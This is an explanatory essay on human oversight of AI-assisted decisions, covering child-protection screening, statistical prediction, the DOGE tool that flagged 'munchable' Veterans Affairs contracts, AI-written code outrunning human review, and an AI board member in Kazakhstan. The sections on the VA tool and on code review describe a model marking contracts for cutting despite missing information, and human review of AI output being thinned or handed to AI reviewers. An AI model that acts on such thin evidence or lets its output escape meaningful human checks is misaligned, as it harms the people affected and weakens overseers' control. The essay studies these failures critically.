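# Human oversight of AI-assisted professional decisions that turn on values and relationships

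## Process, judgement and the case for keeping people in charge

Social workers, judges, doctors, therapists and company secretaries (the officers who run a board's meetings and records) manage processes that AI systems can increasingly analyse, draft and rearrange. A system may rank incoming cases, summarise a file, write up a meeting or propose a decision for a person to sign. Many people in these professions welcome the help but hold that the decisions at the centre of their work rest on values, personal accountability and relationships, and so must stay with people. Human oversight means arrangements that let a person understand, question, reject or stop what an AI system produces. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and professional bodies have pledged to provide it. What it protects depends on which part of a decision the person keeps.

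### A report of neglect, step by step

Suppose a teacher rings a child protection hotline about a pupil who keeps arriving hungry and unwashed. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studies an American county where a hotline worker writes down the allegation and a team of about five social workers, led by a supervisor, usually takes it up the next weekday morning. One member looks up the family's history with the agency, any contact with the criminal courts and other internal records, while another types the main points into a shared document. The team then discusses the case and decides whether to send an investigator, which it does about 30 per cent of the time. Some of the remaining families get a visitor who offers voluntary help, while others hear nothing and often never learn that anyone reported them.

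Most of this is process, meaning the repeatable steps by which an organisation receives, records, sorts and passes on a case. Someone can check each step against a stated standard. An auditor who knew nothing about children could establish whether the worker recorded the allegation and whether anyone searched the court records. England's statutory guidance, *Working Together to Safeguard Children 2026* (2026), sets similar standards for councils, which should acknowledge a report within one working day and finish any assessment within 45 working days of receiving the report. A management article from the London School of Innovation, *Which core processes should AI replace or redesign?* (2025), contains a workable test for such steps, which is whether the organisation can describe in plain language what a good result looks like and how it would measure one in each case.

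The decision whether to send an investigator fails that test. The agency cannot look into every call, and an investigation is itself a burden on the family, as *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) notes of hotline screening in the United States. But not investigating can be worse, and Grimon and Mills calculate from Californian records for 2014 to 2019 that most first-time confirmed victims of maltreatment had already been reported to the agency, which had not investigated. English law has the same tension, since it makes the child's welfare paramount and also presumes that children do best within their families unless compulsory intervention is necessary. The legal trigger for a formal enquiry is "reasonable cause to suspect" significant harm, which nobody can check as they would a deadline. *Working Together* says that understanding harm "involves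 judgement and balance".

Professional judgement is a decision that a qualified person makes when aims conflict or facts are uncertain, and for which that person must give reasons. Discretion is the freedom that law or an employer leaves a professional to choose between permitted options. A team that may lawfully choose either of two options has discretion even if it decides by tossing a coin, but it exercises judgement only if it can explain its choice.

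Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision to those affected and to bear the consequences. In an English council, the Director of Children's Services has professional accountability and the Lead Member, an elected councillor, has political accountability. The guidance also lists what children have told the government they need from the people who help them, including a stable relationship of trust and an explanation when a decision goes against their wishes.

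In such decisions, AI usually provides decision support, meaning a score, summary or draft for the person who formally decides. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had hundreds of items of administrative data to consult on each report. The county introduced a tool that reduces these data to one risk score, a number that ranks people by the predicted chance of a stated event. An override is a worker's decision to depart from what the system proposed.

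Designers can give people several roles in overseeing AI. A human in the loop must act on each AI output before it takes effect. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, contrast this with a human on the loop, who watches a system that runs by itself and steps in when something looks wrong, and a human in command, who keeps ultimate authority over the system. People in all of these roles are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to miss what it leaves out, despite contrary evidence. A team shows this bias if it sees a low score and stops asking about the adult who moved in last month. Some critics think the bias is so strong that people cannot provide the oversight that policies require, and experimenters have tested this claim.

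### The evidence for statistical rules

An older and more awkward objection to keeping people in charge is that they may not be very good at making these decisions. The psychologist Paul Meehl raised it in 1954 in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He asked only whether an expert or an equation forecasts better when given the same facts about a person.

Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe the clinical method as informal contemplation, sometimes with discussion among colleagues, as in a case conference. The morning meeting about the hungry pupil fits that description almost exactly. The mechanical method runs the same facts through a fixed procedure. Across 136 studies, they found that the mechanical method almost always did as well as the clinical method or better.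 Meehl put the share of studies that favoured the clinician at no more than 5 per cent in the 1996 preface to his book, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

Mechanical prediction has only a modest average advantage over expert judgement. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found mechanical prediction about 10 per cent more accurate on average. It was substantially more accurate in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, so in more than half of them the expert was at least close. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covers 67 studies of mental health practitioners, reports only "somewhat greater accuracy" for statistical methods. But even an equation that merely matches the experts is cheaper than they are, and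 it always gives the same answer for the same data.

*Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, is about unwanted variation between judgements that ought to be identical. Such variation differs from bias, which pushes judgements in one direction and so leaves a noticeable pattern. When underwriters at an insurance company priced the same files, their figures diverged far more than the company's executives had expected. In the county Grimon and Mills studied, three or four teams sat each morning, drawn from a pool of about 170 workers, and their membership changed from day to day. If two identical families can get different answers because different people were on the rota, the variation is an injustice to one of them, and no appeal to human values will excuse it. A defender of rules can add that anyone may inspect a written formula and dispute its weights, whereas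 a team may come up with its reasons after it has decided.

This evidence has two limits. First, Grove and Lloyd, in *Meehl's contribution to clinical versus statistical prediction*, highlight Meehl's distinction between gathering data and combining them, and the case for equations concerns the combining. Somebody still has to notice that the child is hungry and get the mother to talk. Second, the studies measure how well people and equations forecast a given outcome, so they are of little help when the parties to a decision disagree over which outcome counts.

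### Decisions that one person owes another

Defenders of human judgement can accept all of Meehl's figures. In its strongest form, their claim is that some decisions are owed by one person to another, and that accuracy alone does not meet that obligation. A mother under investigation can reasonably want, besides a correct result, a decision from someone who has listened to her, who could have been moved by what she said, and who will have to face her afterwards.

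Lipsky (1980), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, laid the basis for this argument in public services. He argued that teachers, police officers, judges and welfare workers make policy because their decisions about individuals add up to what the agency does. He gave three reasons why their discretion persists. First, their situations are often too complicated for complete instructions. Second, the work calls for responses to the human side of a situation, since the public wants compassion for special circumstances as well as impartiality. Third, discretion sustains the worker's self-respect and the client's belief that the worker can help, which gives the welfare state some of its legitimacy. He doubted that society would "abandon decisions about people and discretionary intervention to machines and programmed formats".

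Donald Schön, a theorist of professional education, criticised the view that professionals apply scientific knowledge to reach a given end. He called this view technical rationality, and in *From Technical Rationality to Reflection-in-Action* (1983) he traced it to positivism. It makes replacing the expert with an equation seem natural. The view suits occupations whose ends are settled, and Schön quotes the sociologist Nathan Glazer's examples of health, success in litigation and profit. Glazer ranked social work among the "minor" professions because its ends are shifting and ambiguous. Schön's alternative, reflection-in-action, starts from that ambiguity. Practitioners work out what the problem is while they handle it, and revise their view when the situation surprises them. For example, a team assessing whether a mother is neglectful may realise that it should be asking why nobody has fixed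 her heating.

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, an early program that imitated a psychotherapist, was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he distinguished deciding, a computation that can be programmed, from choosing, which is the product of judgement and can take account of emotion and other things that cannot be quantified. According to Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he accepted that artificial intelligence might be possible but denied that computers should make important decisions, because they lack compassion and wisdom. *Judging Computation* (2024) discusses the passage where he applies this argument to judges and psychiatrists. His objection is moral, so a higher score on a test of legal reasoning does not answer it.

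The weakness of this case is that the human decision it describes is far from the one most people get. Lipsky understood this better than his admirers sometimes do. He reports that prison guards wrote up inmates for "silent insolence", which meant a dirty look. As his publisher, the Russell Sage Foundation, summarises it, overloaded staff cope by rationing their time, screening for the applicants their organisation prefers and rubber-stamping forms. A family gets little compassion from a worker with four minutes and a backlog. So the argument supports human decisions where people are able to pay attention to the case, but gives rather little support to merely requiring a human signature.

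### Predicting an outcome and valuing it

In *Prediction Machines* (2018), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb propose a division of labour that seems to give each side what it wants. They treat AI as a technology that lowers the cost of prediction, which supplies missing information, such as the chance that a particular child will come to harm. They define judgement as the separate task of working out how much each possible result matters. Professional judgement is broader, since it also covers uncertain facts and the duty to give reasons. They argue that judgement in their narrower sense becomes more valuable as prediction gets cheaper.

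A small calculation shows how the two fit together. Let p be the chance that the child will suffer harm if nobody visits, L the loss if that happens, and C the cost of intruding on a family that was coping. Assume, crudely, that a visit always prevents the harm. Staying away then has an expected loss of p × L, and visiting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. The agency should visit when the first exceeds the second, which works out as:

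p > C / (C + L)

If a missed case is 19 times as bad as a needless visit, the agency should visit at any risk above 5 per cent. If it is only four times as bad, the threshold rises to 20 per cent. Data about families cannot show which ratio is right. The division of work therefore seems clear, with the machine estimating the risk and people deciding how bad each kind of error is.

It does not, because someone first has to choose what p is the probability of. The tool in Grimon and Mills's county predicts whether the agency will remove a child to foster care within two years. Its designers chose removal because it is one of the firmer signs of serious concern in an agency's own records, though staff have some discretion over it. That choice is sensible, but it is also a value judgement. It treats social workers' past decisions as the sign of danger, and a tool that predicted hospital admissions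 for injury might rank different families highest. A parent who disputes the ranking may be disputing that choice, which was made years before the teacher called.

The assumption that a visit always works hides another choice. Grimon and Mills distinguish the level of risk from the marginal benefit of one more investigation. A family may score very high and gain nothing from a fifth visit, while a family with a middling score, where a grandmother has just died, could gain a great deal. And if Schön is right, nobody has C and L in mind before the prediction arrives, since the team may discover what is at stake only by discussing the case. Separating prediction from valuation is still worthwhile because it identifies questions that people must answer, though it leaves open whether the person reviewing the score gets to answer them.

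### What a profession adds to a job

An ordinary employee who follows lawful instructions with reasonable care has mostly done what the job requires. A professional has further duties, some of them owed to people other than the employer. The details vary between professional codes, but four duties recur, including competence and confidentiality. Competence means taking on only work that one can do and assess, which is a difficult standard to meet for a professional who signs off a system's output but cannot recognise its errors. Confidentiality covers what clients disclose, including when software records or summarises it.

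Loyalty to the client can conflict with the employer's rules. Lipsky gives the example of doctors at the Veterans Administration, the American hospital system for former soldiers. Its rules barred outpatient treatment except for patients awaiting admission. Doctors put many people on the pre-admission list, but very few of them ever entered hospital. When the administration began to permit outpatient care, one hospital's pre-admission list fell from 122 patients to 73 within five months, and 51 patients transferred directly to the new programme. Lipsky infers that the doctors had been listing patients for admission so that they could treat them as outpatients. People may disagree about whether this was admirable loyalty or wrongful evasion, but software that enforced the admission rule would have ended it. In child protection, it is not even clear who the client is, because the social worker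 deals with a child and a parent whose interests may differ.

Signed work also carries personal responsibility. A named person stands behind the contents, and a regulator may end that person's career if the work was negligent. Clinicians in Danish hospitals seem to take this responsibility seriously. INSEAD Knowledge's *Unravelling the Deep Tensions of Human-AI Collaboration* describes how many of them reordered their work when AI arrived in medical imaging, reading the scan themselves before they looked at the machine's interpretation. They wanted the diagnosis to remain their own. Where work arrives too fast for that, people can be held responsible for errors they had no time to catch. Kandikatla and Radeljić pass on a warning about the "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human takes the blame for a failure that began inside an opaque system. Akwaowo, who works on AI governance at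 Britain's Royal Mail Group, makes a similar point about organisations, saying that accountability remains but becomes harder to locate when staff treat AI outputs as decisions.

### Four questions for any case

An assurance that "a human makes the final decision" fits nearly every arrangement described so far, from a team that argues for half an hour to a clerk who clicks "approve". Four questions help to distinguish them.

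1. What did the AI system do? Putting a file in order, ranking a family and drafting the decision itself leave very different amounts of work for the person who comes next. INSEAD Knowledge found some clinical settings in which the human merely relayed or carried out what the system had decided.

2. Which part of the decision turned on values or a relationship? That part may lie with the front-line worker, but it may equally lie with whoever chose the predicted outcome or set the threshold.

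3. What time, information and power did the reviewer have? LSI calls oversight cosmetic unless the person has the time, context and authority to intervene. Hunte, in *Muses or Oracles*, a communications consultant's essay, applies the same three conditions to professional bodies that have pledged to keep human judgement at the centre of AI use.

4. Who answered to the person affected? The answer should be a name or an office, together with some means by which the mother, the patient or the defendant could obtain reasons and contest them.

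## Using AI to analyse and redesign a public service: the Veterans Affairs contract review

An organisation that wants AI to redesign its work first has to give the system a record of that work. Most large organisations already have one, because the software their staff use records each action. The simplest form of this record, which analysts call an event log, is a table with one row per action, listing the case, the action and the time.

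### From an event log to a new procedure

Suppose a disabled veteran claims compensation. The log records that a clerk registered the claim on day 1 and asked a hospital for the medical records on day 4. The records arrived on day 40, a doctor examined the claimant on day 72, a second clerk asked for the same records on day 75, and an official decided the claim on day 130. Sorting the log by case and then by time gives the path of this one claim. Counting how often one action directly follows another across thousands of claims gives a map of how the office works in practice, which may differ greatly from its manual. Gaps between the times reveal delay, such as the 36 days the hospital took, and repeated actions suggest duplication. Analysts call this technique process mining, and ordinary software can do it without a language model.

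Much office work is missing from the log and recorded only in emails, letters and contracts. A language model can turn these documents into rows for the table, or recognise that "records req." and "asked hospital for file" describe the same action. It can also compare the map with the written procedure and draft a new sequence, perhaps one in which a single clerk requests the records and books the examination on the same day. The note-taking tools that some social workers now use will produce more text of this kind.

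But a log rarely shows why somebody did something. A second request for records may be waste, or the clerk who made it may have noticed that the hospital had sent only half the file. Two officials who read the same papers may be duplicating work or checking each other. Someone has to know what a step was for before calling it wasteful, and a model can learn that only from the staff, their documents or whoever writes its instructions.

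LSI distinguishes replacing a task within a process from redesigning the whole sequence. It thinks replacement suits work with a stable objective and orderly inputs, such as coding invoices, as long as exceptions are rare. Because redesign also changes who is responsible for what, LSI recommends naming an owner for the logic of each decision and listing the events that require a person to step in, such as a novel case or a vulnerable user. The advice is sensible, though it is a management school's opinion and no study backs it. The American government's 2025 review of its contracts for veterans' services started from a deadline instead.

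### A tool written in two days

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) provides health care and benefits to veterans, and runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics. Private companies supply many of its services, and VA says it has 76,000 contracts. In February 2025 President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), got the job of finding contracts that VA could do without. Elon Musk then ran DOGE, a cost-cutting body. Lavingia had nearly 15 years' experience in software and none in health care or government. He started on 17 March and finished a first version of his tool on his second day, using an AI system to help write the code.

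The tool sorted contracts one at a time. It did much less than the process analysis described above, as it used no event log and had no information about the order in which hospital staff do things.

A language model processed each contract twice. It first extracted details such as the supplier, purpose and total value, then assessed whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one the department could do without. Both times the model received only the first 10,000 characters, which ProPublica puts at about 2,500 words. The opening pages of a government contract contain little beyond summary information. Experts who examined the code for ProPublica could not understand the limit, since OpenAI's models accepted inputs more than 50 times as long. Lavingia said he had to use an older model for which VA already had a contract.

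### How the instructions defined "munchable"

ProPublica's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* reproduces the prompt, the written instructions to the model. The prompt sorted services by how directly they involved patient care. Level 0 was direct care, such as a bedside nurse, and Level 1 was "necessary consultants" whose work the department could not bring in-house. The model had to spare both. It had to label as "munchable" anything "multiple layers removed from veterans care", anything VA's own employees could easily do, and programmes on diversity, equity and inclusion, which the prompt did not define. The prompt also listed many "soft services", from data management to recruitment. The list included "Non-Performing/Non-Essential Contracts", even though the model was supposed to determine which contracts those were.

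The central value judgement is in those levels, which treat a service as more important to patients the more directly it touches them. People who run hospitals would dispute that, because a surgeon depends on whoever sterilises the instruments, and a nurse who cannot open the drug chart cannot safely give the drug. Lavingia had no experience of running hospitals, and the prompt included nothing about how VA works or which contracts federal law requires. Like the designers who chose removal to foster care as the outcome for a child protection tool, he had settled a question of value before any reviewer saw a case. But the designers' outcome could later be checked against an agency's records, and whether a contract was "munchable" could not.

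The instructions also conflicted with each other. They protected "maintenance of critical medical equipment" but listed "healthcare technology management" among the soft services, although American hospitals commonly use that phrase for maintaining medical equipment. The instructions exempted audits and compliance reviews, but the model still flagged many of them. In explaining one of these flags, the model wrote that the services were essential to accurate medical records and billing, but classed them as administrative support.

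Another passage listed clarifications "based on past analysis errors". All of them were instructions to mark more contracts for cutting, and ProPublica found none that dealt with a contract wrongly marked. Lavingia thought a DOGE colleague had probably complained that an earlier version was not aggressive enough. Tuning a tool this way builds in a view about which mistakes matter. In the earlier example of visits to families, the equivalent would be to count missed cases but not needless visits, which would push the threshold for visiting towards zero.

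### Wrong values and missing information

The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. Those entries add up to more than $37 billion. Sometimes the model had picked an irrelevant number from the page, and sometimes the file was an outdated version of the contract. The right figures were already in USASpending, a public database, so Lavingia could simply have looked them up instead of using a language model.

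A more serious fault was that missing information counted against the supplier. One contract covered the upkeep of ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients and which the contract called critical safety devices. The model recorded every field as "not found" and still marked the contract munchable, on the ground that it had no evidence of direct clinical support. Lavingia could have set the opposite default with one more line telling the model to send a person any contract it could not identify.

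The model also flagged internet services for VA offices, on the grounds that they were far removed from clinical care and that staff could probably provide them. It flagged more than 500 contracts because the work seemed easy to bring in-house. Cary Coglianese, a law professor who studies government use of AI, told ProPublica that such a judgement requires a sophisticated understanding of medical care, management and the availability of staff. VA had a hiring freeze at the time, as Lavingia acknowledged, and the administration wanted to cut about 80,000 of the department's nearly 500,000 jobs. So VA might not have had the in-house staff that the prompt was written to rely on.

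The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica found that VA had cancelled at least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a gene sequencer used to develop cancer treatments and another to help measure and improve nursing care. The tool may not have caused these cancellations, because officials had been cancelling contracts for weeks before it existed.

### The people who read the list

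Lavingia said that VA terminated no contracts "without human review". He said he passed on a list with the "munchable" contracts at the top, and other people decided what to cancel. He admitted mistakes but said that VA staff had corrected the wrong values, and that he would never recommend that anyone run his code and "do what it says". VA's press secretary called the exercise a "commonsense precedent" and said that contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times.

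Many VA employees told ProPublica that they could not even see who made the final decisions. People had also made careful review almost impossible before the tool existed. One employee was given only a few hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited each justification to 255 characters. Military Times' *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (2026) reports the best figures on reviewers' time, which come from an investigation by VA's inspector general, the department's internal watchdog. On 21 February 2025, a month before Lavingia wrote any code, officials were told to review 1,049 contract actions in fewer than 11 hours. That is one every 38 seconds for the department as a whole, though many offices shared the work. Four days later, senior advisers and DOGE representatives ordered terminations while some reviews were still unfinished.

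Even so, reviewers reduced the number of contracts proposed for termination as their work went on. Of 2,210 contract actions that the inspector general examined, VA terminated 435, terminated and later reinstated another 100, and never terminated 1,675. It reversed almost one in five of its terminations. VA went about six months without one of the reinstated contracts, which paid for audits of the invoices that companies send the department for disability examinations.

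Some evidence supports VA's position. Consulting services made up 86 per cent of the 435 terminated actions, which fits the department's claim that it cut mainly wasteful and duplicative work. The inspector general found that contracting officials had generally followed federal purchasing rules. VA also maintains that the cancellations did not harm care.

VA's own figures were unreliable, however. In May 2025 it told Congress that it had terminated contracts worth $120.9 billion, but the inspector general valued all 435 terminations at about $1.1 billion. One contract that VA had listed at more than $21 billion was worth just over $74 million. Officials blamed a faulty dashboard and employees who did not know contracting terms, so the language model was not the only source of badly wrong figures. VA also reported nearly 600 cancellations, while Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King wrote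 in a letter published by the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee (2025) that staff had analysed more than 650.

ProPublica reported that the same senators had asked the inspector general to look into the use of AI, which they said added "an entire new level of unease". Military Times reports no finding on the use of AI. The most useful evidence for judging the human review would be the number of contracts that the tool flagged but a reviewer kept, along with the reviewer's reasons.

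### When production outruns review

Several of the tool's faults came from its age and from how quickly Lavingia built it. A model given the whole contract, the correct price and a decent description of how a hospital runs would avoid many of them. We need newer evidence to judge what newer systems can do. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from software companies, because AI now produces whole pieces of finished work there.

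Programmers submit code changes as pull requests, which a colleague normally checks before they are merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose management had told them to double their output. It found that AI-written pull requests were merged at the same rate as the rest, after allowing for author, month and size. The AI-written ones were larger, with a median of 66 changed lines against 41. The merge rate is good evidence of the AI's ability but weaker evidence of the quality of its code, because the company's checking of pull requests changed during the same period.

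The share of pull requests that received at least one human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merging, and received about 9 per cent more human comments. Late in the study, the company began letting AI review and approve some changes. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by bypassing human reviewers, who had not become faster.

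Simple arithmetic explains why this is likely wherever output grows and the number of reviewers does not. Let H be the hours reviewers have, N the number of items, s the share they review and t the time they spend on each. Then:

s × N × t = H

If N doubles while H stays the same, the organisation has to halve s × t, by reviewing a smaller share of items or spending less time on each, or let a queue build up. The company in this study cut s by about a quarter, and some of the remaining pressure led to longer waits.

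Software developers who review code describe the same pressure. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 42 per cent of developers felt more pressure than before to review quickly, and 13 per cent felt less. Interviewees said that the size and number of AI-assisted changes strained their attention and led to shallow or missed reviews. They also found it hard to judge how closely to look when they did not know how much of the work the AI had done. However, developers encountered repetitive mistakes less often than before. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed people who review AI-written pull requests, and about a quarter called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a major problem. Submissions that nobody seemed to take responsibility for changed their dealings with authors most.

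The arithmetic also applies to casework, because it depends only on hours, but the percentages probably do not. A software company can test a change automatically and undo it the same afternoon, whereas a veteran wrongly refused compensation may spend a year short of money. A code reviewer can also see all the code under review, while a caseworker sees only a file about a person, which may omit a fact that matters to the decision. Skipping human review therefore looks more dangerous in casework than in software, even if the AI is equally good at both.

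VA's disability claims offer some direct, though weaker, evidence. In December 2021 the department introduced Automated Decision Support, a tool that gathers veterans' records and summarises the medical evidence before anyone decides the claim. KSL published *As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims*, an investigation by The Beam, a newsroom at Arizona State University. It reports that the department counted more than 66,000 errors in collecting evidence in fiscal year 2021 and more than 329,000 in 2026. Employees have complained to Congress that the tool misses key details in documents. VA says there is no evidence that the tool causes errors, and a senior official testified in April 2026 that accuracy was improving.

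The two trends could have separate causes. The totals would have grown anyway, because the PACT Act of 2022 brought in many more claims. But senior reviewers have also been sending back a growing share of decisions, which volume alone would not explain. Even a procedural step like collecting records can affect the decision. If the tool misses a scan, the official who decides the claim may never learn of it, and so has no reason to question the summary.

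### Who may be made to wait

The evidence supports giving AI a good part of the work of redesigning a service. Current systems can complete substantial pieces of work that an employer accepts. In process analysis, AI can extract dates, find repeated steps and draft a new sequence, and people can check the results against the records. But none of these studies let a model redesign a whole casework service and then followed what happened to the people who relied on it.

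The redesign aimed to process disability claims faster. In March 2025 a senior VA official wrote to DOGE that the average claim took 130 days, and that a pilot had brought 3 per cent of recent claims under 30 days. The official wanted to raise that share to 30 per cent, then continue until "only the most complex claims take more than a few days". This might shorten every veteran's wait, but an office can also hit such a target by taking the easy claims first.

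An official might have ten simple claims that each need a day's work and one complex claim that needs ten days. If the simple claims go first, they finish on days 1 to 10 and the complex one on day 20, so the average wait is 6.8 days. If the complex claim goes first, it finishes on day 10 and the others on days 11 to 20, so the average is 15 days. A system told to minimise the average will put the simple claims first. This more than halves the average wait but doubles the wait of the veteran with the complex claim, who may well be the sickest. If new simple claims keep arriving, the complex claim may never be processed. A department could defend either order, but it should know that it has chosen one and is answerable for that choice, as a company's board is for the aims of a redesign it approves.

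Outsiders often cannot find out who made such a choice. In November 2025 Canada published a register of the AI systems its federal government uses or is developing. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries and found that 86 per cent of the systems serve internal efficiency. The entries cover matters such as capabilities, data sources and vendors, but they obscure the discretion and training that staff need to run the systems. Das and colleagues studied the register's text and did not observe the offices, so staff may exercise plenty of discretion that the entries omit. Lavingia's tool had faults, but he put his complete prompt online in late March 2025. Contractors read it and wrote to ask how they could keep their contracts, and anyone who disagreed with his idea of patient care could find the lines that contained it.

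## AI in the boardroom

Directors approve a company's largest decisions, including any redesign of its work, and usually rely on the company secretary to prepare their meetings. British law requires every public company to have a secretary. AI tools now do part of the secretary's work, and at least two boards have also brought an AI system into the meeting.

### Agendas, papers, minutes and private conversations

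Some weeks before a meeting, the secretary agrees the agenda with the chair, then chases managers for their papers and assembles a pack that may run to hundreds of pages. At the meeting, the secretary checks that enough directors are present for a valid decision and that anyone with a personal interest in an item has declared it. Afterwards the secretary writes the minutes, which record what the board decided and, briefly, why. Much of this work is procedural, such as sending the pack out on time or making sure a director who owns shares in a bidder leaves the room.

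Other parts of the secretary's job are harder to audit. Someone has to decide whether a worry about a subsidiary deserves forty minutes of discussion or a line at the end of the agenda. A director may ring the secretary the night before a meeting to say that she distrusts the sales forecast but does not want to embarrass the finance director in front of colleagues. The secretary might get her another set of figures, persuade her to speak up or warn the chair, but the minutes will not mention the call.

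In Governance Intelligence's *AI can strengthen governance but it cannot replace judgement* (2026), Gary Gray, who heads UK company secretarial services at the law firm Pinsent Masons, considers AI suitable for jobs such as planning agendas, summarising long board papers and helping with statutory reports. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Forward-Thinking Boards Are Using AI* describes a Swiss chair who runs his papers through ChatGPT to generate questions, and an Austrian chair who asked a language model to simulate scenarios for an acquisition. The simulations helped the Austrian board decide that the deal was too risky, and its managers now include such scenarios in their proposals. A Stanford paper, *The Artificially Intelligent Boardroom*, predicts that AI will narrow the gap between what managers and directors know, but that everyone will spend longer preparing because there will be more to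 read.

Even the clerical uses involve some judgement. Automating agendas "completely bypasses the chair's strategic thinking", according to an interview study reported in *Using AI for Board Tasks* (Shein, 2025). Megan Pantelides of the consultancy Board Intelligence says in *Aye, robot* (Stern, 2026) that if software records every word, investors who sue the directors may be able to obtain the recording. That is one reason experienced secretaries leave some comments out of the minutes. They have to judge whether an omission protects frank discussion, as with a clumsy remark, or may mislead later readers, as with a director's objection.

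### What the profession says AI cannot do

Gray advises using AI for administration and keeping it away from judgement. He writes that governance is "fundamentally about judgement, accountability and challenge", qualities he calls uniquely human. Mitzi Danielson-Kaslik, a governance practitioner, makes a similar argument in FE News' *AI Might Accelerate Processes. It Still Can't Sit With Ambiguity*. In her experience the difficulty is usually interpretation, as when a transaction falls within the agreed limits but something about it feels wrong. She values the friction that an awkward questioner creates, though she admits that people are inconsistent and sometimes useless late in the working day. *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (Ospanov, 2025) reports that the Institute of Directors, the British directors' body, regards AI as a strategic, ethical and legal matter as well as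 a technical one.

Gray's three qualities need separate treatment, because only some of what he says about them concerns AI's ability. His claim that AI cannot fully understand the circumstances of a particular business, which he makes about judgement, does concern ability, but much of this depends on access to information. A system loaded with 17 years of board papers has more of the company's history to draw on than a director who joined last spring. But if the chair and the chief executive stopped speaking in March and nobody wrote it down, the system has no way of knowing, while a director might have noticed it over dinner. Companies could narrow this gap by recording more, but that would carry the legal risk Pantelides describes.

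Challenging a proposal depends partly on ability, and AI is fairly good at raising objections. A language model can produce ten objections to an acquisition, and it has no fees or future appointments at risk. NTU (2026), a Singaporean university, makes this case for AI on boards, noting that human directors have egos, agendas and careers to protect. But a director's objection also carries weight because the director can then vote against the proposal, insist that the minutes record the dissent, or resign. A director who resigns loses income and standing, so shareholders take notice. Managers who dislike a chatbot's objection can reword the question and try again. This limit comes from the system's lack of authority, which a board could change by giving it the power to delay a vote.

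Gray's statement that these responsibilities cannot pass to technology is a rule about who can be held accountable, and a good one. A court can disqualify a director or order her to pay compensation, but software has no career or assets to lose, however capable it becomes. Governance professionals would do better to base their case on accountability than on claims about what AI cannot understand, which have tended not to last.

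### A vote in Astana

Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, holds the state's stakes in oil, rail, energy and telecoms companies, and the prime minister chairs its board. The fund's *First in the Region* (2025) announced that an AI system called SKAI had become a voting "digital independent member" of the board. SKAI runs on a Kazakh language model and draws on the board's decisions since 2008.

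Official documents describe SKAI's post differently. Ospanov, a lawyer at the Kazakh firm Unicase, reports that the fund, Samruk-Kazyna, notified the stock exchange that SKAI had been elected as an independent director. The fund's *Board of Directors*, part of its report on 2025, counts SKAI among eight members but not among the four independent ones. HKEXnews' *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, a draft listing document for the national railway company, describes SKAI as "an additional member on a pilot basis".

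SKAI's first meeting was in October 2025. According to the government's account, *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, 2025), SKAI presented figures on purchases from domestic producers, which had risen by 75 per cent in a year to 721 billion tenge. The account does not mention a vote. It does report that the number of producers had fallen from 516 to 497, so more money was going to slightly fewer firms. A director who wanted to challenge management might have asked about this first.

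BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026) reports a briefing at which the fund's managing director for digitalisation said that SKAI had taken part in six meetings by early January 2026. Each meeting had three to seven items, and SKAI produced an opinion on each item before voting, so it cast between 18 and 42 votes. It voted in favour of practically everything, as the other members did. Managers seldom put a proposal to a vote they expect to lose, so this record does not show that SKAI is a worse director than its colleagues. But because its votes matched theirs, they are not evidence that it has influenced anything.

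The appointment also seems to have been unlawful. Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies requires directors to be natural persons, meaning human beings. In reply to a minority shareholders' association, the fund said that a separate statute lets the government, its sole shareholder, elect the board. Ospanov points out that this covers who chooses the directors but not who is eligible. TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* (2026) reports that the financial regulator agreed with the association. The regulator said that the rule applies to every joint-stock company, whoever owns it, and that an independent director needs professional judgement and personal responsibility.

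Ospanov also raises practical questions about SKAI's vote. Kazakh directors may not delegate their functions, yet somebody has to load SKAI's documents, configure its part in the meeting and, if the board votes by post, sign its ballot. A court could regard any of these people as the real voter. Ospanov advises investors who deal with the fund to get written assurances against losses in case a decision turns out to be invalid. A lawsuit is unlikely, though, because Kazakh law allows such challenges only by shareholders and by directors who were absent or outvoted, and the only shareholder is the government that appointed SKAI.

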